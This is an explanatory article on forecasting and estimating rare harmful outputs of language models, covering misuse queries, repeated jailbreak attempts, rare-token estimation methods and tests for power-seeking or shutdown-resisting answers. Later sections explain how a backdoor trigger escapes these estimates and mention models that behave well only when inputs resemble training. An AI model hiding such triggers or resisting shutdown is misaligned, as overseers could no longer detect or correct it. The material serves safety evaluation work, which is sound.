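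The other two risks follow from the same line. About one query in 51,000 should have an elicitation probability above 1%. If the model replies once to each of the 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 12%, compared with about 0.1% for one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues studied misuse, meaning attempts to get dangerous information from a model. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological subjects, then made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared them with the results on larger subsets. In a second set of experiments, they studied misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and measured how likely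 it was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions.

They compared the straight-line method with a log-normal fit, which extrapolates from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecasts were too high or too low by a factor of ten on average.

| Forecast | Straight line through the top scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
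|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The log-normal fit relies mostly on ordinary queries, which have little to do with the most dangerous ones. Small errors in the extreme scores can also cause very large errors in the estimate of how often queries cross a threshold. In the misuse experiments, the log-normal forecasts of behavior frequency were typically off by a factor of several thousand, while the straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of about six.

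In the misuse experiments, the straight-line fit underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so the straight-line fit tends to overestimate it. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time.

The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate of 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The detailed results do not include this case, since they cover tests of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 queries, but they do show that larger tests help. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error in worst-query risk by 0.68, but reduced the log-normal fit's error by only 0.08.

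Some forecasts were much further off than the average error of 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 2,500. A developer who relies on one forecast faces a substantial risk of a very large error. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates, which their method does not yet provide.

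Most of the misuse forecasts concern the probability of one exact sentence, but a model could phrase the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted any that contained a key term. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest probability in deployment would equal the highest in the test. This task was easier because the deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling, which leaves less room for errors of many powers of ten.

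The forecasts can also help testers decide where to look for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one, aiming to find the most dangerous query. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever option was more often better. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

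### Repeated attempts at the same prompts

An attacker can also send the same prompts many times. As the attempts increase, the average success rate often approaches 100% along a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues traced this power law to a heavy tail of hard problems, and a short calculation gives its exponent.

After k attempts, the prompts that have not yet produced a failure are mostly those with elicitation probabilities below about 1/k. Suppose that near zero the density of these probabilities is Cp^(b−1), for some constants C and b. The share of prompts below 1/k is then

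(C/b) × k^(−b)

which is a power law with exponent b. If b is 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reduce the share of resistant prompts by a factor of 10. The exact result replaces C/b with CΓ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, but the exponent is the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they attacked several commercial models with 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts. It therefore had no tail of prompts that rarely succeeded, and the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law.

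This also suggests a better way to forecast average success, which is to estimate the distribution of success rates across prompts and calculate the curve from that, instead of extending the curve directly. Prompts that have never succeeded still help, because their number shows how much of the distribution lies close to zero. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated the exponent as accurately as the usual one while using roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

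### Three ways to estimate a rare output

Wu and Hilton studied a different problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a model output a particular token, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The model always outputs its most likely token. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per token, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

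**Importance sampling**, like OpenAI's proposal to oversample risky conversations, makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when two rare words both appear in the input, and each appears independently in one input in 1,000. The failure rate is one in a million. A researcher who samples inputs in which each word appears half the time will see a failure in about a quarter of them. Each failing input is (0.5/0.001)² = 250,000 times as common in this sample as in the original distribution, so it counts as only 1/250,000 of a failure. In 1,000 inputs, about 250 failures give

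250 × (1/250,000) / 1,000 = 1/1,000,000

with a standard error of about 5%. Random sampling would need more than 300 million inputs for the same precision.

The researcher has to know which inputs to favor. Wu and Hilton find them with gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the model's score for the target token. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The random walk did better on the larger models. If neither version finds an input that produces the target token, the estimate is zero.

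**Activation recombination** works without finding such an input. Wu and Hilton record the model's activations just before it chooses a token and split each one into two uncorrelated parts. They then combine every first part with every second part and count how many combinations would produce the target token.

Suppose a failure requires high values in both parts, and each part has one in 1 of every 1,000 inputs. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about 10 high values of each part but has a 99% chance of containing no failure. Recombination turns the sample into 100 million pairs, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 have two high values. The estimated failure rate is 100 in 100 million, or one in a million.

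This is correct only if the two parts are independent, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. Recombination will underestimate the failure rate if high values tend to occur together, and will estimate a risk that does not exist if they never do. Wu and Hilton found that giving the method many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, so the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

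**Multilevel splitting** divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply it to activations, scoring each one by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. A score of zero or more means the model outputs the target.

A simplified version starts with 1,000 activations and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 1,000 again, then moves the copies at random without letting any score fall below the lowest of the original 100. If the survivors' scores reach zero after six rounds, the estimate is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 activations plus the random moves. Parulekar and Liu use 2,000 activations and keep the top 40% in each round, so a one-in-a-billion output takes about 23 rounds.

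The random moves have to follow the distribution of real activations, which Parulekar and Liu approximate with a heavy-tailed formula. They tested the tail's effect on 12 tokens from their hardest set of inputs, strings of hexadecimal characters. With a normal distribution, which has thin tails, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with only one under their default formula. Even a good approximation may lead to activations that no actual text can produce, and recombination has the same problem.

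### The cost of guessing too low or too high

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling performed best. On their largest model, the random-walk version was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for using the same well-chosen guess for every token. But before scoring the estimates, they adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. The adjustment replaced estimates of zero with a small positive number and corrected consistent overestimates or underestimates. A developer could not do this for a real failure, because its true probability would be unknown.

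Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without this adjustment and got a different ranking, which also depended on the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Wu and Hilton's main measure penalizes underestimates more heavily. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

q/p − log(q/p) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For errors of a factor of 1,000, the penalties are about 992 and 5.9. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so Parulekar and Liu designed a family of measures that keep the penalty finite and let the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

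The next table gives their average penalties, and lower is better. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Equal costs, 1 layer | Equal costs, 4 layers | Underestimates cost more, 1 layer | Underestimates cost more, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,547 |
| Activation recombination | 67 | 47 | 8 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 225 | 707 | 83,800 | 538,000 |
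| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 380 | 312,000 | 279,000 |

When the measure penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best, except on a two-layer model, where it tied with recombination. When the measure penalized underestimates more, recombination did best on all three models because it usually overestimates. Importance sampling did badly under both measures because many of its estimates were zero. The size of its penalty depends on the finite value that Parulekar and Liu assign to a zero, so the exact gap between it and the other methods means little.

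A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept has reason to prefer recombination, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed failure. Splitting is more useful for deciding which of many possible failures to investigate, where overestimates waste effort, but it takes roughly 300 to 400 times as long per token. Multiplying splitting's estimates by a safety factor would not fully correct its underestimates, because a few are thousands of times too low. Repeating the calculation does not help either. Five runs on the same token gave similar answers, so the errors come mostly from the method rather than from chance.

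The ranking when the methods use equal compute is also somewhat uncertain. Both teams took as true the probabilities that Wu and Hilton had measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight types of input. A one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in that many runs, so its measured probability has an error of about 50%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable cases, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination, and it did better mainly on the rarest of the remaining outputs.

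The need for true probabilities is also why the models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Measuring them for three models and eight types of input took about 100 billion runs, and larger models need more computation per run. The inputs were also artificial, because each token was drawn independently, and a harmful reply usually consists of many tokens. Neither study shows that these methods would give reliable estimates for a commercial model.

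### Full replies from larger models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to complete replies from larger open models. They estimated the elicitation probability of one query at a time, so they changed how the model replied instead of which inputs it received. They made harmful replies more common with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations.

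Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to a query once in 10,000 tries, and the steered model does so 20% of the time. If every harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely from the steered model, each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. About 100 of 500 replies from the steered model would be harmful, which counts as 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or one in 10,000. In practice this weight varies from reply to reply, and estimates become unreliable if the steered model's harmful replies differ from the original's. The researchers therefore searched for settings that kept the two models similar, for instance by steering only the first part of each reply.

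Their estimates matched those from random sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. To check them, the researchers generated 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests without any steering. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token, but to 74% at least once when it sampled 10,000 replies per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

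Mistakes by the automated judge could account for some of this increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as dangerous after 10,000 tries, even if the model never failed. The much lower share for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's replies. The check also cannot confirm very small estimates, such as the elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion that the method gives Phi-4 for one request, because it uses only 10,000 random replies.

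Angell and colleagues' method addresses a weakness in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who mostly had to use the probability of one exact sentence. But it requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers could not use it on most commercial models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also developed a way to sample rare complete texts, but they tested it on the readability of stories from a small model, not on harmful behavior.

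### When deployment queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they do not study what happens when the distributions differ. Replaying recent conversations, as OpenAI does, can make the assumption more realistic for ordinary users.

If a developer can put an upper bound on how much the mix of queries will change between testing and deployment, they can allow for the change by extrapolating further along the line. Suppose no query becomes more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. The share of queries above any given elicitation probability can then be at most ten times as large, so the forecast for 100,000 deployment queries is no higher than the forecast for 1 million test queries. In the worked example, this would raise the forecast for the worst query from 1.7% to at most 6.5%.

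No such limit exists for kinds of query missing from the test, or for an attacker who adapts queries to the model's answers. Even innocent changes in wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make the rewrites more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's elicitation probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous wording. An elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact wording and may be a poor guide to the same request in other words.

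Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for some of these rewrites to accurately forecast the worst-query risk among the rest. This was a fairly easy test of both assumptions. They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, so most requests had versions in both groups, and the group they forecast was only a little more than twice as large as the one they measured.

### Why a hidden trigger defeats extrapolation

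The straight-line method also assumes that the most dangerous queries in deployment continue the trend among the most dangerous test queries. Jones and colleagues found that many, but not all, of the tails they measured by repeated sampling were close to straight. A backdoor can break the trend, because a query containing the trigger may fail every time while otherwise similar queries almost never fail.

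Suppose the model in the worked example also has a backdoor, and one query in 50,000 contains its trigger. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no trigger. In that case the ten highest scores are the same as before, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is still 1.7%. But the deployment has an 86% chance of including at least one query with the trigger, for which the elicitation probability is 100%. Estimating each elicitation probability more accurately would not help, because the test contains no query with the trigger.

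Low-probability estimation has a similar weakness. Random sampling would essentially never find the earlier example's trigger of ten specific tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If each correct token raised the model's score for the bad output, multilevel splitting could find the trigger one token at a time, using about 5 million samples at 500,000 per token. But if the score stays the same until all ten tokens are present, splitting has no intermediate levels to use, and gradients may not guide importance sampling either. Activation recombination will miss the backdoor if the part of the network that detects the trigger is inactive on every sampled input, because that part will also be inactive in every recombination.

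Trigger detectors in real models may not be perfectly hidden, because a phrase similar to the trigger might partly activate them even when it does not change the reply.

Estimating the probability of a failure does not always require finding an example. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that is practically impossible to predict without computing it. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can estimate the probability of that hash as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random. Similarly, if a researcher could tell from a model's weights that it checks for some ten-token phrase, they could calculate how rarely random text would contain the phrase without knowing what it was.

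Wu and Hilton hope to use such estimates to detect a model that behaves well only when its inputs appear to come from training. They propose a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. A researcher would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under this distribution, defining catastrophe so strictly that the model could not cause one by accident. No current method has come close to making such an estimate for a large model.
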